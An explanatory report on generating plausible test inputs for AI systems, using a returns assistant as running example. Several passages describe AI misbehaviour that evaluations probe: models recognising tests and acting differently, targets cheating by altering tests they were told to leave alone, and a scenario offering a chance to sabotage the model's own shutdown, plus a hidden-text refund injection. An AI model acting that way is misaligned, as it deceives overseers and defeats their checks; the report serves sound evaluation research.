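# Testing AI systems on plausible inputs that no one has tried

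## What plausible but untested inputs are

A plausible but untested input is one that could arise when people use an AI system for its intended purpose, but that no test of the system includes. Developers test a system by checking its responses to inputs, which usually come from a collection such as questions written by experts, photographs from a public dataset, or conversations with an earlier version of the product. Security specialists add attacks, which are inputs that an opponent would construct. Neither practice reliably includes messages that an ordinary person might type but that no tester has thought of. Software engineers, developers of self-driving cars and evaluators of language models have all looked for ways to produce such inputs. The system under test may be an image classifier, a driving controller or an agent, meaning a language model that can act through software tools.

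### A returns assistant

An imaginary online shop has built a returns assistant, an agent that can look up orders, check them against the returns policy, print postage labels and refund customers. Before launch, the shop's engineers write a few hundred test requests. The assistant handles the typical request, which gives an order number, reports that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

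A customer might paste the confirmation emails for two orders, one for boots and one for a coat, into a single message and ask to return the boots. Halfway through the message, she says her sister will take the boots, so she wants to return the coat instead. A shop worker would know what to do, or at least which question to ask, but an assistant that acted on the first request would refund the boots.

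A program that strings random symbols together can also produce a message to the assistant. Practically no customer will ever send it.

The inputs that someone has already tested (*T*) are a subset of those that could arise in use (*P*), which are a subset of all the inputs that anyone could write down (*A*). The kettle request is in *T*, the random symbols are in *A* but not *P*, and the boots-and-coat message is in *P* but not *T*. This report is about inputs of that last kind, the set *P* \ *T*.

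Far more inputs are possible than plausible. A message box that takes 200 characters from an alphabet of 100 symbols allows 10⁴⁰⁰ different messages, nearly all of them gibberish. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, describe the same disproportion for images, where only a tiny portion of the vast number of possible pixel combinations mean anything for a given task.

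The nesting is a simplification, since engineers do sometimes test gibberish. Tests also cover *P* very unevenly. *RealSWE* (2026) compares 718 requests that real users typed to coding agents with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two sets of programming tasks. Of the real requests, 88% were sparse and underspecified, along the lines of "Server crashes on empty input, fix it," compared with only 7% of the benchmark problems. The other benchmark problems read more like polished issue reports, with reproduction steps and other details that real users rarely supply.

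### Distribution, validity and attack

An input distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs in some setting. The shop has at least two, one for its test requests and one for the requests customers send. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the inputs in the system's training or test data.

There is no sharp line between inputs that resemble the training data and inputs that don't. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), changing the brightness of images by a certain amount lowered a classifier's accuracy by about 13%, but it still labelled more than 80% of them correctly. The definition of "out-of-distribution" doesn't settle whether those images count. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal separate four kinds of data that are called out-of-distribution (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions) and warn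 that progress on one can be mistaken for progress on all of them. The line is even harder to draw for language models, because their training data is so broad. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) created a clear case by training a model from scratch on stories generated by GPT-4, which were expected to contain no typing errors, and then introducing errors. With a commercial model, nobody can say with much confidence that a customer's message resembles nothing in the training data, though the shop can say whether its own tests included anything like it.

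An untested input need not be out-of-distribution at all. The kettle request with a new order number is untested and thoroughly ordinary.

Validity is a weaker requirement than plausibility. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human can confidently give it a label from the task's own domain. A picture of a car is not a valid input for an animal classifier, although the classifier will still label it as an animal. By the same standard, a message to the returns assistant is valid if a shop worker would recognise that it is about a return. A return request in rhyming Latin is valid by this standard but hardly plausible. Plausibility is harder to define, and testers measure it in several competing ways.

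An adversarial input is one that someone builds to make a system fail. For example, a fraudster might attach a receipt with an instruction in white text to approve every refund. Image testers have long used tools that change pixels almost imperceptibly until a classifier errs. Riccio and Tonella point out that these tools simulate a malicious attacker and that such corruption rarely occurs in the field unless a camera malfunctions, so the results matter more for security testing than for functional testing. Neither kind of test replaces the other, because an assistant that ignores the white text can still wrongly refund an ordinary request.

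### Why a held-out test set misses her message

The standard way to test a learned system is to train it on one part of a collection and measure its accuracy on the rest. Lohn (2020) notes in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that developers almost always draw the held-out part at random from the same samples as the training data. If the collection matches real use, the error rate on the held-out part is a fair estimate of the error rate in use. But anything missing from the collection is also missing from the held-out part. If nobody in the shop's files changed her mind halfway through a message, no random split will put such a message in the test.

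Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) turned this into a general critique in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*. A held-out score weights every example equally, so it is most sensitive to common inputs and least sensitive to rare ones. If one message in 200 contains a change of mind and the assistant fails on all of them, accuracy falls by half a percentage point. The score also weights every failure equally, so a driving system that misses a can on the street loses as much as one that misses a pedestrian. And because the score is an average, developers have little reason to ask which examples failed or whether they have something in common. Rostamzadeh and colleagues write that this kind of testing "actively discourages" the search for corner cases. They make the same criticism of tests under distribution shift, which still estimate the likelihood of error,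 but against a different reference dataset.

They say testing used to be broader, citing a 1986 method for evaluating language systems that combined a random sample of inputs with a second set that expressed the same meaning in many different wordings. They attribute the later reliance on held-out sets to the success of statistical language processing in the 1990s. Their short position paper includes no experiment, so the claim about what discourages researchers rests on argument. The claim about coverage has had more support since. For example, *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that collisions, near-misses and extreme cut-ins are so rare in recorded driving logs that standard benchmarks often under-sample the main risks.

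*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how language-model agents handle something like the boots-and-coat message. It tested models on 125 automatically graded tasks in code, mathematics, database queries, summarisation and tool use. Models received each task in two ways: as a direct request, and through a conversation in which a simulated user arrived at the same request by replacing some requirements and withdrawing others. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59.2% of the tasks when it got the request directly, 34.4% in the easiest version of the conversation and 18.4% in the hardest. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 60.8%, 37.6% and 22.4%.

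Longer conversations are harder in general, so the researchers also ran a control of equal length in which the user stated the final request at once and then only confirmed it. The mean score was 0.734 in this control, compared with 0.778 for the direct request and 0.469 for the conversation with changes, so length alone does not account for the loss. The hardest figures are a poor forecast for the shop, because the hardest conversations in a related calibration run averaged 37 turns, and few people revise a return that often. The easiest version is a closer comparison, and even there the models' success rate fell sharply.

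*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) observes that most benchmarks assume a user who has one fixed aim and states it accurately and completely. The study examined 16,596 sessions from ten weeks of use of a commercial agent platform. Among sessions on which two automated judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user asked for and what the user wanted. The mismatched sessions took more tool calls and received lower scores from people. The figure suggests that muddled requests are common enough to deserve tests, though outsiders cannot check it because company policy keeps the data private.

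Filling the test set with real conversations helps. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) uses them because a set made entirely of polished expert questions will miss important failure modes, but it also adds expert-written and synthetic prompts for situations that real queries rarely cover. Recorded conversations also go out of date. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) used a public collection of a million user queries from 2023 and 2024, and found that prompts shifted over time, between groups of users and between regions. Seegmiller and Preum trained small models (7 to 14 billion parameters) on prompts from one setting, then compared them on prompts from another setting with models trained on that second setting. The models trained on the wrong setting lost 73% of the comparisons on average. This loss rate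 doesn't directly measure how many of their answers were wrong.

### What can go wrong in the judging

After a tester runs the boots-and-coat message, the test needs a way to decide whether the response is a failure, which testers call a test oracle. For many programs there is no easy way to know the right answer in advance, a difficulty that *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) calls the oracle problem. The kettle request has one right outcome, but the customer's message has at least two acceptable ones, since the assistant may start the return of the coat or first ask her to confirm. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes this as typical of agents, which can give different and equally acceptable responses to the same query on different runs.

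A test can report false failures if its oracle, the method for deciding whether an answer is correct, is poor. In Riccio and Tonella's study, five tools altered or generated images of the digit 5 and reported a failure whenever the classifier answered anything else, on the assumption that each image was still a 5. Human assessors then checked the images, and among the house-number images they accepted as valid, only 38% on average were still a 5.

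The system may also respond differently because it is being tested. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", though they use the term in two ways. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the capability to tell evaluation from real deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses it for models that condition their reasoning or responses on cues that they are being evaluated.

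Models' ability to tell tests from real use is well established. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues showed 12 models a mix of test transcripts and real ones and asked which was which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. One of the questions was whether an exchange seemed to have arisen naturally, with spontaneous phrasing and an informal tone, qualities that a scripted kettle request lacks.

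The effect on behaviour is much less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that steering a model's awareness of tests changed its safety-relevant behaviour, but that the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed explicit remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models and found small effects at most. Even so, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

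### The central difficulty

To find more messages like the customer's, testers need a generator, which is anything that produces test inputs, such as a person, a program, a simulator or a trained model. They also need a way to keep the inputs realistic, which is difficult with every method.

1. The inputs that testers want are not on file, so a generator must produce them.
2. A generator that roams freely over *A* will almost always land outside *P*. Testers therefore need a judge of realism that throws out the random symbols and keeps the customer.
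3. People are slow and expensive judges, so testers often train a model for the job. It learns from recorded inputs, such as past chats, driving logs or photographs.
4. What such a model measures is resemblance to the record. It does well on new inputs that look like old ones. On a realistic input that looks like nothing in the record it has no examples to go by, and those are the inputs that the search is for.

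You can't tell from a low score whether no customer would send the message or simply no customer has sent it yet.

Image testing sometimes confuses unfamiliar inputs with invalid ones. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) notes that recent studies define invalid inputs as those under-represented in the training set, and filter them with out-of-distribution detectors. These detectors can also fail to recognize unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes should not be expected to identify unfamiliar inputs. Models that estimate how likely an image is can even rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. In the experiments in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), some models trained on pictures of animals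 and vehicles rated house numbers as more likely than those pictures.

Riccio and Tonella measured both errors. They tested two automated validators, each a network trained to compress and rebuild the images in the training set. The validators rejected inputs that they rebuilt poorly. One generator, DeepJanus, redrew house numbers as plain black-and-white shapes, unlike the colour photographs in the training set. Both validators rejected all 46 of its images that human assessors agreed were valid. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the validators passed every image from a generator called Sinvad, including four that the assessors agreed showed no real object. Those four images contained fragments familiar from the training set that did not form a meaningful whole.

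The samples are small, but the validators agreed with people in 78% of cases overall, so a learned filter can still be useful. Its mistakes in the DeepJanus case fell on realistic inputs that differed from the record. The shop could expect similar mistakes. If every customer in its chat log asked about one order at a time, a filter that learned from the log would probably reject the message about the boots and the coat, and a threshold loose enough to admit it would let more gibberish through. If the log held some messages about two orders and others in which customers changed their minds, the filter might accept a message that combined the two. That would depend on how the filter represents messages, and the shop could not tell from the log alone whether it would accept the combination.

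## Deciding which inputs count as plausible

Before building a filter, the shop has to decide which inputs the filter should let through. "Could arise in intended use" doesn't give an engineer a yes-or-no test for a message, though it is clear enough as an idea, so testers use one of four working definitions. They may count an input as plausible if a written description of use covers it, if a model trained on past inputs gives it a high probability, if a knowledgeable person thinks it could happen, or if a judge can't tell it from a real input. Each definition misclassifies different inputs.

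### A written description of use

Telephone engineers used such descriptions decades ago. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines a program's operational profile as its inputs and their relative frequencies. The tester picks test cases in proportion to those frequencies, records how long the program runs between failures, and stops when a statistical model indicates that failures are rare enough. Because the tester samples inputs at the rates at which users would send them, the tester can estimate how often the program will fail under that profile without trying every possible input, though the estimate is only as good as the profile.

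Profiles usually list operations because there are too many individual inputs to list. Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, gives a profile for Fone Follower, a lightly disguised AT&T service that forwarded calls to whatever numbers a subscriber had entered. Some of its rows are below, with the number of tests each would get if a tester divided 1,000 tests strictly by share of use.

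| Operation | Share of use | Tests out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 | 180 |
| Fax call | 0.15 | 150 |
| Subscriber enters phone numbers | 0.10 | 100 |
| Audit of the phone number database | 0.009 | 9 |
| Add a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Recover from hardware failure | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

If tests were divided according to this split, a tester would have to run a million of them to expect one test of hardware recovery, even though a botched recovery could affect every subscriber. Musa therefore considers how critical an operation is as well as how often it occurs.

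The shop could draw up a similar table, with rows for returns, refunds and questions about postage. The boots-and-coat message would fall under returns, so it would count as plausible under the profile. But the returns row doesn't include details such as pasted emails or changes of mind, so a tester could follow the profile exactly, write only tidy requests about single orders, and still miss her message. Splitting the table into finer rows would help only with variations that somebody had already thought of.

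*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for suppliers to the European Space Agency, describes several ways a profile can be wrong. A new program has no record of use. Adding a feature to an old program changes how often people use the other features. If the shop let its assistant arrange exchanges, for example, some customers who would have asked for a refund would ask for a different size instead. Programs such as word processors have as many profiles as they have kinds of user. A tester can construct an average user, but possibly no one uses the program that way. Strigini and Littlewood add that there is no definitive way to measure a profile's accuracy, even after real use has revealed the true profile. They still advise comparing the assumed profile with the real one, because a large difference means the test results may be misleading.

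Researchers have tried to apply the idea to learned systems. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, argue that attack-style testing ignores the operational profile and so is likely to waste tests on inputs that are unrealistic or very rare. They propose searching for failures that are relatively likely to occur in use. A second paper, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates how robust the classifier is in each cell, and weights the cells by how often real inputs will fall in them. This gives an estimated probability of misclassification per input, which the researchers demonstrate on simplified cases. The weights are difficult to obtain because nobody can list the operations of an image classifier the way Musa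 listed those of a telephone service, so the tester has to estimate them from data.

Developers of self-driving cars use the operational design domain, which describes driving conditions without giving their frequencies. Ryan and McDermid's *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* cites the definition in SAE J3016, a standard for driving automation. The domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, including restrictions on weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. A foggy night on a motorway is plausible if the domain includes fog, night and motorways. Developers need no record of past driving to apply this test to any simulated scene.

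Ryan and McDermid argue that relying too heavily on human categories such as fog, rain and junctions creates false confidence, because a neural network works on arrays of numbers and may perform poorly on scenes that people find easy. They show a photograph of street art that an object detector labelled as a bus. They also cite the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in which an automated car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. They would rather focus on working out which conditions the network itself can handle, though they are unsure how feasible that is.

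Painted walls and people pushing bicycles belong in any ordinary description of a city, so a tester who applied the design domain would accept both as plausible. The criticism therefore doesn't show that the domain gets plausibility wrong. But the domain also includes an enormous number of other scenes and gives the tester no reason to pick these two.

### High probability under a learned model

A tester can train a generative model on recorded inputs instead of describing use in words. Training makes the model assign those inputs a high probability density, meaning a lot of probability for the volume they occupy. The tester then picks a threshold and rejects any new input whose density falls below it. This method would be convenient if it worked, because it needs no list of operations and gives every input a score.

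*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick and four colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence against using a model's likelihood to judge whether an input is plausible. Image models in the study gave high likelihood to pictures of house numbers, which they had not been trained on. The researchers measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. A model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.464 on new photographs from the same set and 2.389 on house numbers.

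Summed over the 3,072 numbers in each image, the average difference in log-likelihood is about 3,300 bits, which makes the density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high for a typical house number as for a typical photograph. The scores of the house numbers as a whole were shifted towards higher likelihood, so a handful of odd images did not cause the result. The same reversal appeared when a model trained on pictures of clothing scored handwritten digits, and it appeared in three different families of generative model. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs.

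For example, a list of 1,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), is a point in 1,000-dimensional space. The probability density at that point is proportional to *e*^(−*r*²/2), where *r* is its distance from the origin, so the density is highest at the origin, where all 1,000 numbers are zero.

Samples practically never land near the origin. Their squared distance from it, *r*², is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so *r*² is about 1,000 and *r* is about √1000 ≈ 31.6. The standard deviation of *r* is only about 0.7, so nearly every sample lies between 29 and 34 from the origin. The density there is lower than at the origin by a factor of *e*⁵⁰⁰, or roughly 10²¹⁷. Samples still land there because the volume of a thin shell at distance *r* grows in proportion to *r*⁹⁹⁹, which outweighs the falling density until *r*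 reaches about 31.6.

Now suppose another source produces lists with half the spread. Its points lie about 15.8 from the origin, where samples from the first source essentially never fall. Yet their density under the first source's formula is about *e*³⁷⁵ times that of its typical samples, so a filter that keeps high-density points would keep all the lists from the second source. Nalisnick and colleagues give a related explanation for a simplified class of image models, attributing the difference in likelihood to the location and variance of the two datasets and the curvature of the model.

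A tester could instead accept only points whose density is close to the usual value. This would reject both the origin and the half-spread lists. But a single score can't capture every way an input may be odd, and this test would accept a list with 31.6 in the first place and zeros in the other 999, which has the same density as an ordinary sample but looks nothing like one.

Later researchers tried to correct the likelihood. One approach, the likelihood ratio, compares an image's likelihood under two models, one of which has learned from perturbed images. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) reports that this approach's performance varied with the brightness of the house numbers. One version separated house numbers from photographs with an AUROC of 0.947 at normal brightness and 0.995 at a fifth of normal brightness, but 0.312 at 1.8 times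 normal brightness, which is worse than guessing. Other methods in the comparison varied less, and the paper's own method stayed between 0.807 and 0.965.

*The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) also criticizes the house-number collection, for a distribution mismatch. But the 2018 finding doesn't depend on that collection, since the images of clothing and handwritten digits gave the same reversal.

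These experiments all used images, so they don't show how a current language model would score the shop's messages. A language model computes the probability of a message by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words, so a long message almost always gets a lower probability than a short one. The message with two confirmation emails pasted in would score far below "where is my refund". Dividing the log-probability by the length removes that penalty, but then a message that repeats one sentence fifty times may score very well, because each repetition is easy to predict.

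### A person's judgement

A tester with no record of use can still ask someone who knows the users. The shop's returns staff could confirm in a few seconds that a customer might send the boots-and-coat message, and could rule out the return request in rhyming Latin just as quickly. They don't need to have seen either message before, because they know that customers change their minds and that sisters borrow boots, even if the chat log contains no example of either.

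If the tester asks whether a message *could* arrive, an imaginative person will say yes to almost anything, including the Latin message. It is better to ask whether the clerk would be surprised to see such a message among a year's requests, because this ties the answer to how often such messages arrive.

However, people see too few inputs to judge low rates well. Suppose the shop receives a million messages a year and one in 100,000 is of some unusual kind, so about ten of these arrive each year. A clerk who reads 10,000 messages a year has about a 10% chance of seeing one, so most clerks could truthfully say they had never seen one. A system that serves everybody will receive inputs outside any one judge's experience.

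Experts' forecasts have a mixed record as well. Strigini and Littlewood think that engineers who know a physical plant well can usefully judge how often its control functions will run. They write that judgements made before launch are often inaccurate for systems that people use directly, because users use new functions in unforeseen ways. A conversational assistant is much more like these systems than like a physical plant.

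Reviewing a generated message should be easier than forecasting one, since the reviewer only has to recognise a use rather than think of it. That is a reason to let a program propose inputs and have people approve them. Reviewers still have blind spots, though, and checking each message takes staff time. The shop could reasonably have its clerks review a few hundred candidates, but not a few million.

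### Indistinguishability from real use

The last definition counts generated inputs as plausible if a judge can't tell them from real ones, so the tester doesn't have to say what makes an input plausible. The tester mixes generated and real inputs, and the generated ones pass if the judge does no better than chance at picking them out. This approach has become attractive for testing language-model agents, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it, and a judge model can stand in for the agent being tested.

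*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) applies it to Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, tests another, the target. The auditor writes the user's messages and normally invents everything else, including the system prompt (the standing instructions to the target), the tool definitions and the code the target works on. These inventions often reveal to the target that it is being tested.

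Their measure is the realism win rate. A judge model receives two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use. The prompt states that one of them is a test, and the judge ranks them by realism. The researchers repeat this, comparing the same audit transcript with each of a set of real ones. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the audit as more realistic. A judge that could not tell audits from real use would give a win rate of about 50%.

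The main experiment tested whether the target would cheat by changing tests that the user had asked it not to change. In each of five scenarios, the target had to fix a bug but could not satisfy one of the tests. The researchers ran ten audits of each scenario, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge. The average win rate was 4.6% with Petri's default settings and 32.8% when the auditor had a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. With the default settings, the judge often explained its choice by calling the audit transcript "too clean". It gave that reason much less often once the auditor had real material.

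The judge still identified the audit in about two-thirds of pairs. The extra realism also made no significant difference to how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Kissane and colleagues call this result preliminary and suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested.

Real materials helped much less when the scenario itself was suspicious. In another audit, the target learned that a new version was about to replace it and had the chance to sabotage the shutdown. Even with the library, the win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the auditor's instructions to make the scenario more detailed and realistic raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the library to those instructions raised it only to 19.3%.

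A realistic scenario can still look suspicious. The researchers also had the judge compare pairs in which both transcripts were real, drawn from coding work and from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick the harmful conversations as the tests. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A filter built on Sonnet's verdicts would therefore discard genuine requests because they were harmful, and those may be the ones a safety tester most wants to keep.

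A companion study, also from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tried to improve the user's wording in audits for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers showed a language model without chat training many real user prompts, each paired with a short description. Given a new description, the model could then write a prompt like a real user's, and the auditor could use the model as a tool. When the audits' opening messages were judged alone, their win rate rose from 23% to 47%, close to indistinguishable from real users' messages. The win rate of the full transcripts did not improve.

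The judge's written reasoning indicates why. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 21% of transcripts without the tool and 7% with it. It still cited the conversation's harmful subject and its neat storyline, in which the user's troubles escalated in an orderly way. When it mistook a real conversation for the fake, it often cited harmful content but rarely a neat storyline. The storyline therefore looks like a real difference between audits and real conversations, whereas the suspicion of harmful content is at least partly the judge's bias. For the shop, typing errors in the boots-and-coat message won't make a test convincing if the customer then explains her problem in four well-ordered steps.

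The win rate has also been criticized because it can depend on which transcript the judge reads first. Menon, working in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, compared ten audit transcripts with ten WildChat conversations and varied the order. With Sonnet 4.5 as judge, audits won 30 to 43 percentage points more often when they came second. With Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Sonnet wrote that one transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but judged it genuine when it came second.

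Showing each pair in both orders balances out this effect, and Menon recommends doing so. Even after balancing, the paired comparisons disagreed with individual scores. When the same judges scored each transcript by itself from 0 to 10, no audit had a higher average score than any real conversation, which implies a win rate of 0% for the audits. The balanced comparisons gave win rates of 28% to 45% for Sonnet and 4.4% to 7% for Opus. Seeing two transcripts together apparently made the judges less sure of themselves, and it isn't obvious whether judging transcripts singly or in pairs better resembles the situation of an agent that begins to suspect a test.

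The rise from 4.6% to 32.8% probably reflects a real improvement, because Kissane and colleagues also found improvement in direct ratings of realism and in how often the target remarked that it was in a test. The 32.8% figure itself is much less informative, because it depends on the judge and on a comparison set of 25 to 30 real transcripts from a narrow range of uses. In a small pilot by Menon, audits of shutdown resistance and scheming that used the same kind of real materials never fooled Opus 4.5, even when placed second, the favoured position.

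Like filters trained on past inputs, the win rate favors inputs that resemble past ones, and better measurement wouldn't remove this limit. A generator that copied old transcripts would win about half of its comparisons and find nothing new.

### Matching the definition to the system

A written description suits systems whose inputs fall into operations or conditions that engineers can list, such as a telephone exchange or a car restricted to certain roads. Testers can also use an operational profile to decide how to divide their effort, which they can't do with an operational design domain.

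Learned densities are safest to use when the input is a few measured quantities, such as the speed of the car ahead and the distance to it. Recorded data can cover two or three dimensions fairly well, and typical samples lie much closer to the densest point than they do in high dimensions. In two dimensions, a sample from a standard Gaussian is on average only about 1.25 standard deviations from that point. For whole images or messages, the raw likelihood is too unreliable to be the only reason for rejecting an input.

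Human judgement is the natural choice for a new product with no record of use, and for any small batch of inputs where a wrong rejection would be a serious mistake. Comparison with real transcripts fits agents that may react to being tested, if their developers have suitable transcripts. The transcripts should match the audits in subject as well as format. Otherwise a judge can pick out an audit about a medical emergency just because all the real conversations are about software.

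The shop will need more than one definition of "plausible". Before launch it has no transcripts of customers talking to the assistant, so it can start with a rough profile based on its call-centre records and have the returns staff review generated messages. After a few months it can correct the profile from the logs and compare whole test conversations with real ones. The shop should keep the boots-and-coat message if the staff recognise it as something a customer would send, even if a model trained on the logs gives it a low score.

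## Having people use the system

The shop's returns staff can recognise a plausible message, but somebody has to write it first. The simplest way to get one is to have a person use the assistant. Software testers do this through exploratory testing, in which they choose each new input after seeing what the program did with the last one.

James Bach (2003), in *Exploratory Testing Explained*, defines exploratory testing as "simultaneous learning, test design, and test execution." A scripted test, in which someone fixes every step in advance, is the opposite extreme, and most testing falls between the two. Cem Kaner published a longer definition after two workshops in 2006, which adds the interpretation of results to Bach's three activities. *Exploratory Testing*, a page from Bach's consultancy Satisfice, credits Kaner with coining the term in the 1980s. It compares the procedure to science,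 where nobody is sure how a real experiment will turn out, unlike a demonstration in which a teacher mixes two liquids knowing that they will turn blue.

### A session, step by step

Exploratory testers can easily lose track of what they have done. Jonathan Bach (2000), in *Session-Based Test Management*, describes how he and his brother James organised the work for a demanding client:

1. The tester starts from a charter, a short written statement of what to test or what problems to look for.
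2. The tester works for about 90 minutes without email, meetings or phone calls.
3. The tester tries something, looks at the result and decides what to try next. If something important turns up outside the charter, the tester may follow it.
4. The tester fills in a session sheet with notes, bugs, open questions and a rough breakdown of the time.
5. The tester and the test manager go through the sheet together.

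The example sheet comes from a session on the View menu of a mapping program, in which the tester concentrated on zooming. At street level, the program asked for the second CD even when it was already in the drive. When the tester zoomed in quickly, the street names did not appear. A script that zoomed in once at a normal pace would probably have missed the second bug.

For the returns assistant, the charter might be: "You bought two things and want to send one back. Get your money." Suppose a tester pastes in the confirmation email for a pair of boots, and the assistant handles it correctly. She then pastes in two emails and asks to return the boots, and the assistant starts the return without checking which order she means. She wonders whether it reads to the end of a message before acting, so she asks to return the boots, then adds in the same message that her sister will take them after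 all and she'd like to return the coat instead. The assistant refunds the boots. To see which detail matters, she tries the same change of mind with only one email, then in a separate message. Nobody had to think of the boots-and-coat message in advance, because the assistant's response to the earlier message suggested it.

James Bach argues that once a test script has run without finding a problem, running it again is usually much less likely to find one than running a new test. The argument is weaker for agents, whose responses vary between runs, so the shop has some reason to repeat a test that passed.

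Two experiments have compared exploratory testing with testing from written cases. In *Are Test Cases Needed*, Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013) studied 51 students and found the two approaches equally effective at detecting defects. Exploratory testing needed less preparation and produced fewer false reports. Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues ran 90-minute sessions with 24 practitioners and 46 students and found exploratory testing more efficient, with a comparable number of false reports. Both experiments used conventional software, so they are only indirect evidence about conversational agents. They do suggest that a team with little time to prepare can let people explore without finding fewer defects.

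### Using the system and attacking it

Exploratory testing doesn't by itself limit testers to plausible inputs. James Bach's sample charters for a decision-analysis program include one for testing realistic scenarios of use and another for manipulating the program's files to see how it handles "pathological" ones. Customers and attackers can both explore a system, but they differ in what they want from it.

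The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separated these aims in a pilot of its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, the pilot report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, covers seven applications from five organisations. NIST tested the applications with fixed prompts, red teaming (people trying to make the system misbehave) and field testing. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes field testing as a way to investigate how people engage with AI in regular use.

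The instructions NIST (2025) gave the two groups show the difference. In the meal-planning task, red teamers had to get the application to produce recipes with allergens or other prohibited ingredients, or to withhold food information a user had requested. Field testers had to plan a meal that suited their own diet and keep messaging the application until they felt they had the information they needed. Afterwards, NIST asked the red teamers how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, and asked the field testers how likely they were to cook the meal.

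Red teamers and field testers could both find the system suggesting a nut recipe for someone with a nut allergy. But the red teamer may have used messages that no one looking for a recipe would send, while the field tester's messages are at least ones that a real user might send.

NIST published example scores for three of the combinations of application and task. Higher scores mean more risk, with a maximum of 10. NIST warns against comparing one application with another, so the table should be read along the rows.

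| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each method gave the highest score for one application. For application B, ordinary use scored as riskier than attack. The field-testing score for B averages 3.58 from trained annotators who read the dialogues and 5.00 from the testers' questionnaires. The annotators saw slightly more risk in the red-team dialogues (3.75). The field testers raised the score by rating the application as mediocre for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, although their answers gave it a risk score of zero for revealing spoilers. NIST did not ask the red teamers about helpfulness or satisfaction. Field testing therefore picked up disappointing answers, a failure that matters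 to users but that people looking for spoilers had little reason to report.

These illustrative scores from a pilot don't establish which method finds more failures in general. NIST has continued to develop the approach and published a planning manual for such evaluations in September 2026.

### Honest inputs

Even people who aren't attacking a system send it very different kinds of messages. An honest input comes from someone who has a real need and states it in their own way. A clumsy input has something wrong with its form, such as typing errors, missing facts, events in the wrong order or a mixture of languages. An inventive input asks for something the designers did not foresee. One message can be all three, but testers need different methods to draw out each kind.

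To write honest inputs, testers need a situation without suggested wording. If the shop's instructions say "request a refund for a damaged item," many testers will type "I would like to request a refund for a damaged item." The shop could instead give twenty people vouchers, let them order clothes they might keep, and ask them to send back whatever they don't want. Someone whose new boots pinch might write, "They're fine in the morning but by lunch I can't feel my toes, is that normal or should I go up a size?" She has told the assistant that she has worn the boots for at least half a day, which may matter under the returns policy, and she has asked for advice before asking for a return.

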